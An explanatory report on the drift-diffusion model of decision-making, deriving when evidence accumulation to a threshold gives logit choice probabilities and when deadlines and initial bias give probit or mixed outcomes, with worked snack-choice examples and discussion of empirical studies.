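# When noisy evidence accumulation produces logit choice probabilities: thresholds, deadlines and initial bias

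## The drift-diffusion model and the logit rule

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) describes mathematically how people and animals choose between two options when their information about those options is noisy. Evidence for one option over the other accumulates with random fluctuations, and the decision-maker chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold or time runs out. The logit rule, which economists and psychologists routinely fit to choice data, is a simpler formula that converts the values of the options into choice probabilities without modeling time. Under some conditions a drift-diffusion process produces exactly the logit choice probabilities, and under others it matches them only roughly or not at all. How well they match depends mostly on what ends the process.

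Someone at a vending machine is choosing between a chocolate bar and a bag of nuts. She likes the chocolate a little better but can't read that preference directly. Instead, she keeps a running balance of impressions, such as how the bar tasted last time, how hungry she is, and whether chocolate would make her keyboard sticky. On average these impressions slightly favour the chocolate, so the balance usually tips that way, but sometimes a run of contrary impressions tips it towards the nuts. If she chooses the chocolate, say, 73 per cent of the time over many choices, we would like to know how that frequency relates to how much better she likes it.

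A person's choices can vary even when her tastes are fixed. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, imagine a chooser who picks one of several QR codes and receives a euro for every black square in it. Each code has 441 squares and a fixed value. But a chooser who has time to inspect only four random squares per code will pick differently on different occasions.

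### The parts of the model

Call the chocolate a and the nuts b, and write v(a) and v(b) for their values. The model tracks one quantity, the net evidence Z in favour of a, which changes according to

dZ = δ dτ + σ dW.

Over a very short time dτ, Z changes by a steady amount δ dτ plus a normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance σ² dτ. The *drift* δ is the average rate at which evidence accumulates for a over b. In a choice between goods, it equals the value difference v(a) − v(b), so it is zero for someone who is indifferent. The *noise* σ sets the size of the shocks, and W is Brownian motion, the running sum of the shocks when σ = 1.

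The equation does not specify when the process stops. The *threshold* β is the amount of net evidence she needs to make a choice. She takes the chocolate when Z first reaches +β, and the nuts when it first reaches −β. A *deadline* T is an externally fixed time at which she must choose, whether or not Z has reached a threshold. The *starting point* ζ is the net evidence at time zero, between −β and +β. It is above zero if, for example, she bought chocolate yesterday and leans towards it before she has looked at anything.

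Suppose δ = 1 and σ² = 2, with no thresholds. After one second, Z has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41, so it wrongly points to the nuts 24 per cent of the time. After four seconds, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.83, so the error rate falls to 8 per cent. Waiting helps because the mean grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time.

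The unit of evidence is arbitrary, because multiplying δ, σ, β and ζ by the same number changes no choice or response time. Anyone who fits the model must therefore fix one parameter by convention, and most researchers fix the noise, as Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) explain in *Diffusion Decision Model*. This report sets σ² = 2, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do. That value arises naturally if the evidence for each snack fluctuates independently with variance 1 per second, because the difference between them then fluctuates with variance 2. It also shortens the formulas, since 2βδ/σ² becomes βδ. A published fit that used σ = 1 can be converted by multiplying its drift, threshold and starting point by √2. Ratcliff and colleagues also place the lower boundary at zero instead of −β, so their "boundary separation" corresponds to 2β and their starting point to β + ζ.

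Response times also include *nondecision time*, the time a person needs to take in the options and move a finger. It doesn't affect which option the person chooses when the decision runs to a threshold, but it can under a deadline, because it leaves less time for gathering evidence.

### Where the model comes from

The idea began in statistics during the Second World War, when Abraham Wald and, independently, George Barnard worked out how to test a hypothesis by taking observations one at a time and stopping once the evidence was sufficient. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, give an example of Wald's procedure, the sequential probability ratio test. A bag holds a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A tester draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to a running total, and each tail adds ln(0.4/0.5)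 = −0.223. To keep both kinds of error at about 5 per cent, the tester answers "trick" when the total reaches ln 19 (2.94) and "fair" when it reaches −2.94. Among all tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest tosses on average. If observations come more and more often and each adds less and less evidence, the running total becomes a drift-diffusion process.

Stone in 1960 and Laming in 1968 applied processes of this kind to human choices and response times, according to *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006). The early versions predicted the same distribution of response times for errors as for correct answers, which data rarely show. The entry on the model in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, credits Roger Ratcliff with fixing this in 1978 by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Researchers later moved from perception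 to preference. Busemeyer and Townsend published an accumulation model of preference in 1993, and in 2010 Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, and separately Milosavljevic and colleagues, proposed the version in which the drift reflects the options' values. This stretches the model somewhat, because Ratcliff and colleagues intend it for decisions that take a second or two, not slow ones such as which car to buy. Choosing a snack is probably near the edge of that range.

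Recordings from monkeys give some support to the idea that the brain physically accumulates evidence. In experiments that Gold and Shadlen review, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their net direction with an eye movement whenever it is ready. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region between the visual and eye-movement areas, begin to reflect the evidence about 220 milliseconds after the motion starts. Before the monkey chooses the target they represent, their firing rate rises, reaching roughly the same level some 70 milliseconds before the eyes move on both fast and slow trials. Electrical stimulation helps distinguish drift from accumulated evidence. Stimulating motion-sensing neurons changed choices and response times as if the dots had moved more strongly, while stimulating LIP had a smaller effect on choices, as expected from adding a constant to Z.

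Those ramps were averages over many trials, and an average can look smooth when the single trials do not. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* reports simultaneous recordings from many LIP neurons, whose combined activity represents the model's running total on individual trials. Gold and Shadlen wrote in 2007 that nobody knew where the brain computes that total, and later work has tended to find the process spread across many areas. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, found signs of integration across most areas of the mouse brain. Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *No Central Executive?*, review similar recent findings, which favour decisions that emerge from recurrent computation across many areas over a one-way hierarchy. The location matters little for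 choice frequencies. The common firing rate just before the eye movement matters more because it looks like a threshold, though it comes from tasks in which the animal was free to answer when ready.

### Logit, softmax and probit

The *log-odds* of a over b are ln(P(a)/P(b)), the logarithm of the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b. They are zero at fifty-fifty and positive when a is the likelier choice. The *logit rule* makes them proportional to the value difference:

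ln(P(a)/P(b)) = k (v(a) − v(b)), or equivalently P(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−k (v(a) − v(b)))).

The factor k is the *inverse temperature*, a name borrowed from physics. At k = 0 the chooser flips a coin, and as k grows she picks the inferior option ever more rarely. *Softmax* is the same rule for any number of options. The probability of choosing a from a menu A is

p(a, A) = exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ exp(v(x)/λ),

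where the sum runs over every option x in the menu and the noise level λ is 1/k. Economists call it the multinomial logit model. The *probit rule* uses another curve: P(a) = Φ(s (v(a) − v(b))), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s is a scale factor.

The table sets k = 1 and chooses s = 0.616, so that the two rules agree at a value difference of 1.

| Value difference | Logit: P(a) | Logit: log-odds | Probit: P(a) | Probit: log-odds |
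|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.00 | 0.891 | 2.10 |

At a difference of 2, the logit and probit curves lie one percentage point apart, and an observer would need about four thousand choices at that difference for the gap to equal two standard errors. The gap is easier to see where mistakes are rare. At a difference of 4, the logit chooser picks the worse option 1.8 per cent of the time and the probit chooser 0.7 per cent.

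Both rules have an older justification that involves no process. The modeller adds a random error to each option's value and assumes that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Independent errors with a type I extreme value distribution (a skewed bell curve) give softmax, and normal errors give probit in a choice between two options. This approach assumes the error distribution, whereas in a drift-diffusion model the shape of the curve follows from how the evidence accumulates and how the decision ends, so researchers can check it against something other than the choices. But a logit curve in the data does not establish that a diffusion process produced it. The curve is equally compatible with the account of Matějka and McKay, who in 2015 derived softmax from a chooser who acquires costly information optimally.

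### Luce's choice axiom

With three or more options, the logit rule also implies that the odds between any two don't depend on the other options available. If the chocolate has a value of 2, the nuts 1 and an apple 0, with λ = 1, softmax yields probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the odds of chocolate to nuts are 2.72 to 1. If the machine runs out of apples, the probabilities of chocolate and nuts become 0.731 and 0.269, and the odds are still 2.72 to 1.

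Duncan Luce made this property an axiom in 1959. His axiom states that the probability of choosing a from A equals the probability that the choice from A falls in a subset B that contains a, times the probability of choosing a from B alone. For the snacks, this gives 0.910 × 0.731 = 0.665. The axiom means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain.

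Softmax obeys the axiom because the sum over the menu cancels when we divide p(a, A) by p(b, A). To prove the converse, assume that in every pair each option has some chance of being chosen. Pick any option c, give it the score 0, and score every other option x by its log-odds against c when only those two are on offer. By the axiom, the odds of x to c are the same in any larger menu, so p(x, A) = p(c, A) exp(score of x). The probabilities add up to one, so p(c, A) = 1/Σ exp(score), which gives softmax. If a menu lacks c, adding it does not change the odds among the other options, so softmax holds there too. The scores are unique except that one may add the same constant to all of them.

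The axiom is demanding. Suppose chocolate and nuts each sell half the time, and the owner adds a second chocolate bar that differs only in its wrapper. If the new bar sells as well as the original, the axiom implies that each product gets a third of the sales. Most people would instead expect the two bars to split the chocolate buyers and the nuts to keep their half.

Luce's theorem does not by itself establish the logit rule, because the scores it provides need not be the values that drive the evidence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study a softmax in which each option's score is its value divided by a noise level, plus a fixed bias towards that option. These choices satisfy Luce's axiom, but their log-odds are not proportional to value differences unless the biases are equal. Finding stable odds across menus therefore supports the softmax form but does not establish what the scores measure.

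### Who ends the decision

Bogacz and colleagues distinguish two ways of running a two-option experiment. In *free response*, the participant answers in her own time, which the model represents as Z reaching a threshold. The net evidence at the moment of choice therefore always has the same size, β, but the decision time varies. Under *interrogation*, the experimenter ends the decision at a set time T, and the participant immediately chooses whichever option the net evidence then favours, however strong or weak that evidence is.

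With an unbiased start, free response gives an exact logit with k = β, while interrogation gives a probit with s = √(T/2). The logit column of the table therefore describes a chooser with β = 1, and the probit column describes one who is interrupted after 0.76 seconds. The two curves are close, but their slopes are set differently. In free response, the chooser sets the slope, and so the precision of her choices, by deciding how much evidence she wants. Under interrogation, whoever chooses the deadline sets it, and an early enough deadline leaves her with little more than her initial bias.

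Real tasks often fall between the two. In the response-signal procedure that Ratcliff and colleagues describe, a signal arrives at an unpredictable moment and the participant must answer within 200 to 300 milliseconds. By then some decisions have reached a threshold and others have not. The unfinished ones might end in a guess or in a choice based on partial evidence, and researchers could not determine which by fitting the model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues model the deadline differently. Their chooser compares the options on a menu in pairs, and when time runs out she takes the option she currently holds and discards the unfinished comparison.

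Knowing that an experiment had a time limit is therefore not enough to tell which formula applies. If the limit is five seconds and nearly everyone answers within two, we can treat the choices as free responses, unless people lowered their thresholds because they knew about the limit.

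## Two options, stopped by a threshold

With an unbiased start and no deadline, the log-odds of choosing chocolate over nuts are exactly βδ, the threshold times the drift. The proof uses a quantity whose expected value never changes, and the rest is mostly algebra.

### The choice probability

That quantity is exp(−δZ). Without thresholds, the net evidence Z at time τ is normal with mean δτ and variance 2τ. For a normal Z with mean m and variance s², the expected value of exp(−cZ) is exp(−cm + c²s²/2), which here equals exp((c² − cδ)τ). Setting c = δ makes the exponent zero at every τ, so the expected value stays at 1. The drift pulls exp(−δZ) down just enough to offset the noise, which pushes its average up because the exponential function curves upwards.

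The same calculation works from any later moment, so the expected future value of exp(−δZ) always equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. The standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. She can't change her expected wealth by choosing when to leave the table, provided her wealth stays within fixed bounds while she plays. Here exp(−δZ) stays between exp(−βδ) and exp(βδ) until the decision, so its expected value at the decision is still 1. At that moment Z equals β with probability P(a) and −β otherwise. Writing P for P(a), we get

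P exp(−βδ) + (1 − P) exp(βδ) = 1.

Replacing the 1 on the right with P + (1 − P) and collecting terms gives

(1 − P)(exp(βδ) − 1) = P (1 − exp(−βδ)).

The last bracket on the left is exp(βδ) times the bracket on the right, so P/(1 − P) = exp(βδ). Therefore

ln(P(a)/P(b)) = βδ, or equivalently P(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)).

For a general noise level σ, the log-odds are 2βδ/σ², which matches the error rate that Bogacz and colleagues give. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, use the same martingale argument for a process that starts anywhere between its thresholds. The formula has long been known in probability theory, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues credit Clithero (2018) and Webb (2019) as the first in economics to point out that a value-based diffusion process yields logit probabilities.

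The result can also be seen by reflecting paths. Flipping a path of Z that ends at +β upside down gives a path that ends at −β. The original path is exp(βδ) times as likely as its mirror image, because the ratio depends only on the final value of Z. Every path to the chocolate pairs with a path to the nuts in this way, so the odds of choosing the chocolate over the nuts are also exp(βδ). If decisions ended at varying levels of evidence, as they do under a deadline, the ratio would vary from path to path and the choice probabilities would no longer be exactly logit.

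A path and its mirror image also take equally long, so the early versions of the model predicted that errors would be as fast as correct answers. Wang and Zaman compared response times for the two choices in online polls, in which 42 students and 164 paid online workers chose between pairs of films, composers and other items. They found no pair for which the median response time depended significantly on the choice. But they corrected for testing dozens of pairs, so they could easily have missed small differences.

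### The mean decision time

The quantity Z − δτ is also a martingale, since subtracting δτ removes the drift, and its expected value is zero throughout. At the decision, then, the expected net evidence equals δ times the expected decision time. The expected net evidence is βP − β(1 − P), or β(2P − 1), and substituting the logit formula for P turns this into β tanh(βδ/2). (The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.) Dividing by δ gives

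mean decision time = (β/δ) tanh(βδ/2).

For small x, tanh x is close to x, and for positive x it is always below x. The mean decision time is therefore longest, at β²/2, when the options have equal value. When one option is much better, tanh is close to 1 and the mean time is close to β/δ, the time a decision would take without noise.

Suppose δ = 1 and β = 0.849. Then exp(−0.849) = 0.428, so P(a) = 1/1.428 = 0.700, and the mean decision time is 0.849 × (2 × 0.700 − 1) = 0.34 seconds. With β = 1.442, P(a) rises to 0.809 and the mean decision time rises to 0.89 seconds. The table gives results for other value differences.

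| Value difference δ | β = 0.849: P(a) | β = 0.849: mean time (s) | β = 1.442: P(a) | β = 1.442: mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.36 | 0.500 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.34 | 0.809 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.29 | 0.947 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.20 | 0.997 | 0.36 |

Eliminating β and δ gives the mean decision time, as a fraction of its maximum, in terms of the choice probability alone: 2(2P − 1)/ln(P/(1 − P)). Mean decision time keeps falling even after choices have become almost perfectly consistent. When the chooser picks the better option 75 per cent of the time, her decisions take on average 91 per cent as long as a toss-up. At 90 per cent they take 73 per cent as long, and at 99 per cent, 43 per cent.

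### The threshold as inverse temperature

In the log-odds βδ, the threshold β is the logit rule's inverse temperature, so the noise level λ in softmax is 1/β. Raising the threshold from 0.849 to 1.442 multiplies the log-odds by 1.70 at every value difference.

A chooser who doubles her threshold squares her odds of picking the better option, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. Her mean decision time also rises. It is close to β²/2 for a near tie, so it quadruples, and close to β/δ for an easy choice, so it only doubles.

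The threshold sets how much net evidence the chooser needs before she stops, but her accuracy also depends on δ. With β = 0.849 and the same threshold, she is right 70 per cent of the time when δ = 1 and 97 per cent of the time when δ = 4.

A low fitted inverse temperature may only mean that someone was in a hurry, though people often take it to mean that she can barely tell the options apart. Choice frequencies alone can't distinguish these explanations, because doubling the threshold has the same effect on them as doubling all the value differences. Response times can help, because a lower threshold makes decisions faster, while smaller value differences make them slower.

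The polls contain a likely example. The students, supervised by a researcher, took 3.18 seconds on average and chose the less popular item 21 per cent of the time. The online workers, who were unsupervised, took 2.11 seconds on average and chose it 30 per cent of the time. Wang and Zaman attribute the difference to low engagement and build that into a model of their own, but a lower threshold would also make choices faster and more random. The percentages combine many people's choices, though, so some of the apparent randomness is disagreement about which film is better.

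### Choosing snacks in a hurry

*The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time* (Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues, 2010) tests the threshold more directly. Eight Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours rated 50 snacks on a scale from −2 to 2. They then made 750 choices between pairs of snacks with different ratings. The pictures appeared for 20 milliseconds, and students chose by looking left or right. At the end, each student had to eat the snack from one randomly selected choice. Every student did this twice, once with instructions to choose only when sure and once, in a separate session, with instructions to choose as quickly as possible. Neither session had a deadline, so both count as free response.

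Under high time pressure, the students took 426 milliseconds on average and chose the higher-rated snack 75.7 per cent of the time. Under low time pressure, they took 574 milliseconds and chose it 83.2 per cent of the time, although with only eight students the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The researchers fitted the model to each session separately. The threshold averaged 0.060 under high pressure and 0.102 under low pressure (p = 0.033), in units where σ = 0.1. Drift grew with the rating difference at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 0.127 per rating point under high pressure and 0.123 under low pressure. Time pressure therefore seems to have lowered the inverse temperature mainly by lowering the threshold, though drift may also have varied more from trial to trial (p = 0.09).

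The size of the threshold effect is less certain than these averages suggest. The individual thresholds published for the low-pressure session average 0.116 rather than the stated 0.102, and one student's threshold of 0.255 accounts for much of the increase.

The worked example uses thresholds that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived from this study. To convert from σ = 0.1 to σ = √2, we multiply the published figures, 0.060 and 0.102, by 14.14, which gives 0.849 and 1.442. This treats each published figure as the distance from zero to a threshold, as Milosavljevic and colleagues define it, but their response times suggest that it is the full distance between the two thresholds. Excluding the estimated nondecision time, decisions took an average of about 76 milliseconds under high pressure and 195 under low pressure. With β = 0.849 and the fitted drift for high pressure, the formula predicts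 118 milliseconds for the easiest pairs and 304 for the hardest. Halving β to 0.42 gives 54 to 86 milliseconds, which includes the observed average. Under low pressure, halving β to 0.72 also gives a range that includes the observed average. The values 0.849 and 1.442 still work as illustrations, and their ratio is unaffected, but they are probably about twice the students' real thresholds.

The study also offers some support for a drift proportional to the value difference. When the researchers estimated the drift separately for each rating difference, a straight line fitted the estimates closely (r² of 0.99 under low pressure and 0.95 under high pressure), but four rating differences are too few to rule out moderate curvature. The best-fitting model also let the drift and starting point vary between trials, which the exact logit result does not allow.

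### What the logit rule assumes

In general, the log-odds are 2βδ/σ². For them to be proportional to the value difference, the drift must be proportional to the value difference, and the noise and the threshold must be the same for every pair.

If the drift instead grew with the square root of the value difference, quadrupling the difference would only double the log-odds, and a logit curve would fit the choices badly. If the drift were the difference between the logarithms of the values, the choices would still follow a logit curve, but with the logarithm of value on the horizontal axis.

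If noise grows with the values of the options, the same value difference produces less reliable choices when both values are high. Suppose σ² = v(a) + v(b) and β = 1. A chooser comparing values of 2 and 1 has log-odds of 2/3 and picks the better option 66 per cent of the time. With values of 11 and 10, the log-odds are 2/21 and she picks it 52 per cent of the time. An analyst who fitted the logit rule separately to low-value and high-value goods would find a lower inverse temperature for the high-value ones.

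A chooser who demands more evidence when the stakes are high would cause a similar problem, because her inverse temperature would change from pair to pair. The proof also requires a threshold that stays constant during each decision. If the threshold falls over time, slow decisions end with less evidence than fast ones, and the mirror-image argument no longer gives a single ratio.

### Evidence that arrives in steps

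Evidence doesn't have to accumulate smoothly. Our snack chooser might recall one impression at a time, each adding a separate step X to a running total S. Suppose that the steps are independent draws from one distribution, and that she decides when S first reaches or passes +β or −β. A result known as *Wald's identity* covers this case. If she decides after N steps, then

E[exp(−hS)/M(h)^N] = 1, where M(h) = E[exp(−hX)].

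E is the expected value, and h can be any number for which M(h) is finite and at least 1. The identity follows from the martingale argument. Each step multiplies exp(−hS) by a factor with expected value M(h), so dividing by M(h) after every step keeps the expected value at 1.

The number of steps is random, but we can remove it by choosing an h for which M(h) = 1. Setting h = 0 works but reveals nothing. If the average step favours the chocolate, M(h) starts at 1 when h = 0 and at first falls as h increases. Since some steps favour the nuts, it eventually turns and rises without limit. It therefore passes through 1 exactly once more, at a positive value we can call h\*. (This requires that extreme steps be rare enough for M(h) to be finite.) At h\*, the identity becomes E[exp(−h\*S)] = 1. If S lands exactly on a threshold, the same algebra as before gives

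ln(P(a)/P(b)) = h\*β.

The log-odds are therefore proportional to the threshold for any distribution of the steps, apart from *overshoot*, the amount by which the last step carries S past the threshold. Whether they are also proportional to the value difference depends on how h\* changes with value. For normally distributed steps with mean m and variance s², h\* = 2m/s², so the logit rule in value follows if m is proportional to the value difference and s² is constant.

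Wald's coin test illustrates the identity. With h = 1, M(h) for the trick coin is 0.6 × (0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.5/0.4) = 1, so h\* = 1 and the log-odds of a correct answer equal the threshold. A threshold of ln 19 therefore gives odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent accuracy. Because of overshoot, the actual error rate is slightly under 5 per cent.

### Counting impressions

A process that counts impressions gives a logit curve on a different scale. Suppose impressions favouring the chocolate arrive at random moments at an average rate of r_a per second, and those favouring the nuts at a rate of r_b. Mathematically, these are two independent *Poisson processes*. The chooser decides when one count leads the other by k. Whatever has happened so far, the next impression favours the chocolate with probability r_a/(r_a + r_b), so the lead moves up or down by one each time and lands exactly on +k or −k,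 with no overshoot. The equation for h\* is

(r_a exp(−h) + r_b exp(h))/(r_a + r_b) = 1,

and its nonzero solution is ln(r_a/r_b). The log-odds are therefore k ln(r_a/r_b), or equivalently

P(a) = r_a^k/(r_a^k + r_b^k).

With k = 3 and rates of 2 and 1, the chooser picks the chocolate with probability 8/9, or 0.889. With rates of 11 and 10, the probability is 1331/2331, or 0.571. The mean decision time is k(2P − 1)/(r_a − r_b), which gives 2.33 seconds for the first pair and 0.43 for the second. Choices between two highly valued options are therefore faster and less accurate, whereas a drift-diffusion process with constant noise would give both pairs the same choice probabilities and mean decision time. The example of value-dependent noise above is similar because the variance of the difference between two Poisson counts grows at the rate r_a + r_b.

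If the rates are proportional to value, the counting process produces an exact logit in the logarithm of value. If instead r_a = exp(v(a)), it produces an exact logit in value with inverse temperature k. A good logit fit on one of these scales is therefore evidence about how value affects the rates, as well as about how the decision stops.

The log-odds are proportional to the threshold because the chooser stops at a fixed difference. Wang and Zaman analyse another Poisson model, in which each option has its own count and the first count to reach K wins. The winning margin then varies, and the log-odds are no longer proportional to the threshold. With rates of 2 and 1, raising K from 1 to 2 to 3 gives log-odds of 0.69, 1.05 and 1.33, whereas stopping at a fixed lead of 1, 2 or 3 gives 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.

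### Predicting accuracy and response time together

The threshold and drift determine both choice frequencies and mean decision times, so the same values must fit both. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested this with the moving-dots task. They assumed drift is proportional to motion strength, the share of dots moving together. Accuracy then reaches 75 per cent when βδ = ln 3, or 1.10, and the mean decision time falls to half its maximum when βδ = 3.83. The motion strength that halves the mean decision time should therefore be about 3.5 times the strength that gives 75 per cent accuracy, whatever a person's threshold or sensitivity to motion.

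Six people, including two of the researchers, judged dots whose motion strength ranged from zero to 51 per cent. When the researchers let accuracy and response time have separate sensitivities, the estimated ratio between them was 3.4, with a standard error of 0.2. A model in which people respond to a single moment of strong evidence or else guess, without accumulating evidence, predicts a ratio of 1. Across the researchers' five experiments, the average ratio stayed between 2.9 and 3.6, and it was lowest when people compared the contrast of two patches instead of judging motion.

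In another experiment, participants aimed for a mean response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest displays. The fitted threshold, converted to σ² = 2, rose from about 0.7 under the fastest instruction to about 1.8 under the slowest. By the β²/2 formula, this increase lengthens decisions on those displays from about 0.25 to 1.7 seconds. Sensitivity fell only slightly, from 28 to 25. As in the snack study, the instructions mainly changed the threshold, but this experiment had only two participants.

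The assumption that drift is proportional to stimulus strength fitted the data less well. Under the slowest instruction, the model fitted better if drift grew with motion strength raised to the power of 1.4. When people had to detect a faint patch, the estimated powers were 1.55 and 2.48. Accuracy in these conditions does not follow a logit curve in stimulus strength. But once Palmer and colleagues allowed for the curvature in the speed experiment, the estimated ratio was 3.6, close to the prediction. The link between accuracy and response time therefore held even where drift was not proportional to stimulus strength.

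Palmer and colleagues could detect that curvature because they controlled the motion strength precisely. Researchers usually measure a snack's value by asking people to rate it, so a curved relation between value and drift can look the same as uneven steps in the rating scale.

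## Two options, stopped by a deadline

Suppose our snack chooser has no threshold, and a friend in the queue asks for her answer after T seconds. She names whichever snack the net evidence favours at that moment, so her choices follow a probit rule. If she does have a threshold, her choices follow a mixture of the logit rule, which applies when she reaches the threshold in time, and whatever rule she uses when she doesn't.

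### The sign of the evidence

At time T, the net evidence Z is normal with mean ζ + δT and variance 2T. She chooses the chocolate if Z is above zero, so

P(a) = Φ((ζ + δT)/√(2T)).

With an unbiased start, this becomes Φ(δ√(T/2)), a probit whose slope grows with the square root of the time allowed. If δ = 1, she chooses the chocolate 69 per cent of the time after half a second, 76 per cent after one second and 89 per cent after three. With enough time, she almost never picks the worse snack, however small the difference in value.

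The result isn't a logit because decisions stopped by a deadline end with different amounts of evidence. By the mirror-image argument, with δ = 1, the odds that a decision is right are 1.65 to 1 if it ends with 0.5 units of evidence and 7.4 to 1 if it ends with 2 units. Averaging over all these decisions produces the probit.

*Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (Srivastava and Leonard, 2014) describes the chooser as comparing the evidence at the deadline with a single criterion. That criterion need not be zero. If she says "chocolate" only when Z exceeds c, we replace ζ with ζ − c in the formula. We therefore can't tell from choices made at a deadline whether someone leaned towards the nuts from the start or demanded extra evidence for the chocolate at the end.

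### Early deadlines

The expression inside Φ is the sum of a bias term, ζ/√(2T), and a value term, δ√(T/2). As T shrinks, the value term goes to zero and the bias term grows without limit. Any nonzero starting point therefore almost completely determines the choice if the deadline is early enough.

Suppose she bought nuts yesterday and starts at ζ = −0.3, although she likes the chocolate better (δ = 1). After 0.01 seconds, she chooses the chocolate 2 per cent of the time. Raising the value difference δ to 4 would increase this to only 3 per cent. With δ = 1, the chocolate's share rises to 33 per cent after 0.1 seconds, 50 per cent after 0.3 seconds and 69 per cent after one second. The two options are equally likely at time |ζ|/|δ|, when the average accumulated evidence cancels the bias.

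Choices made at several deadlines can test this. A probit fitted separately at each deadline T has an intercept of ζ/√(2T) and a slope of √(T/2). As the deadline moves later, the intercept should shrink and the slope should grow, but their product should stay at ζ/2.

The formula makes early choices almost deterministic, which is unrealistic if the starting point varies between occasions. Suppose the starting point is normally distributed with mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.36. With a very early deadline, she chooses the chocolate only when she starts above zero, which happens on roughly 20 per cent of occasions. Her choices look random, but we can't infer from their frequencies how much she values either snack.

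Relying on the initial bias can still be sensible. In *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, Moehlis, Brown and colleagues work out the best starting point for judging which of two stimuli is present when one is more common. If the common stimulus appears with probability Π and the drift is +δ or −δ, the best starting point in our units is ln(Π/(1 − Π))/δ, whatever the deadline. For moving dots that go right on 70 per cent of trials, with δ = 1, it is 0.85. At T = 0.1, an observer with this starting point answers "right" almost every time and so is correct on 70 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent for an unbiased start. By T = 4, the evidence has made the bias nearly irrelevant, and the accuracies are 93.0 per cent with the bias and 92.1 per cent without it.

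### How many decisions are unfinished

When people may answer at any time before a deadline, they stop accumulating evidence either when it reaches a threshold or when time runs out. Their choice frequencies depend on how often time runs out first.

Let S(T) be the share of decisions that have not reached a threshold by time T, starting from ζ = 0. We begin with equally good options, so δ = 0. Let p(x, t) be the density of unfinished decisions with net evidence x at time t. With σ² = 2, it satisfies

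∂p/∂t = ∂²p/∂x²,

which also describes how heat spreads along a metal rod. The thresholds act like ends held at zero temperature, because a decision that reaches one leaves the unfinished group. A cosine wave cos(kx) is zero at both thresholds if k is π/(2β), 3π/(2β), 5π/(2β) and so on, and the equation makes it shrink at the rate k². Writing the starting point as a sum of these waves, letting each one shrink and adding up the area that remains, we get

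S(T) = (4/π) [exp(−q) − exp(−9q)/3 + exp(−25q)/5 − …], where q = π²T/(4β²).

The deadline and threshold enter only through the ratio of T to β².

| Deadline T | Share still unfinished when δ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1β² | 95% |
| 0.5β² | 37% |
| β² | 11% |
| 2β² | 1% |

After a time of about 0.2β², the first term of the series is accurate enough, and the share of unfinished decisions halves every 0.28β². Doubling the threshold quadruples the time needed to finish a given share of decisions.

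When one option is better, drift multiplies the density at x by exp(δx/2 − δ²T/4). Adding up the area again gives

S(T) = (2/β) cosh(βδ/2) Σ (−1)ⁿ (kₙ/rₙ) exp(−rₙT),

where n runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on, kₙ = (2n + 1)π/(2β), rₙ = kₙ² + δ²/4, and cosh x is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). Srivastava, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models*, write the density of unfinished decisions as a sum of normal curves instead, which needs fewer terms when the deadline is early.

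Stronger drift shortens decisions, so a deadline interrupts close choices most often. With β = 1.442 and a deadline of one second, 39 per cent of decisions are unfinished when the options are equal in value. That share falls to 32 per cent at a value difference of 1, 17 per cent at 2, and 1.5 per cent at 4.

The worst case is therefore δ = 0, where the mean decision time is β²/2 and a deadline of 2β² is four times as long. As a rule of thumb, a deadline at least four times the mean decision time for near ties interrupts at most about 1 per cent of decisions. The mean should be measured without a deadline, because a deadline cuts off the slowest decisions and lowers the average. The time limit must also include nondecision time. For the unhurried students in the snack study, the threshold was probably nearer 0.72 than 1.442, which makes 2β² about 1.04 seconds. Adding roughly 0.38 seconds of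 nondecision time gives a limit of about 1.4 seconds from the moment the snacks appear. A longer limit would hardly affect their choices, provided it didn't lead them to lower their thresholds.

Without a deadline, a fixed threshold implies that a few decisions between equally good options take extremely long, even though further sampling would reveal nothing. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* treats this as a problem for the model and suggests that thresholds that move closer together over time could solve it. A separate process that cuts off deliberation would also solve it, and would act much like a self-imposed deadline.

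### What happens to an unfinished decision

When time runs out, a person can choose the option favored by the evidence she has, pick either option with equal probability, or keep the choice she made before considering the evidence. These fallback rules can give very different choice frequencies.

Suppose first that her initial choice is the chocolate with probability π and the nuts otherwise. She holds it provisionally while she compares the two from an unbiased start. If the evidence reaches a threshold by time T, she takes the option that threshold indicates. Otherwise, she discards the evidence and keeps her initial choice.

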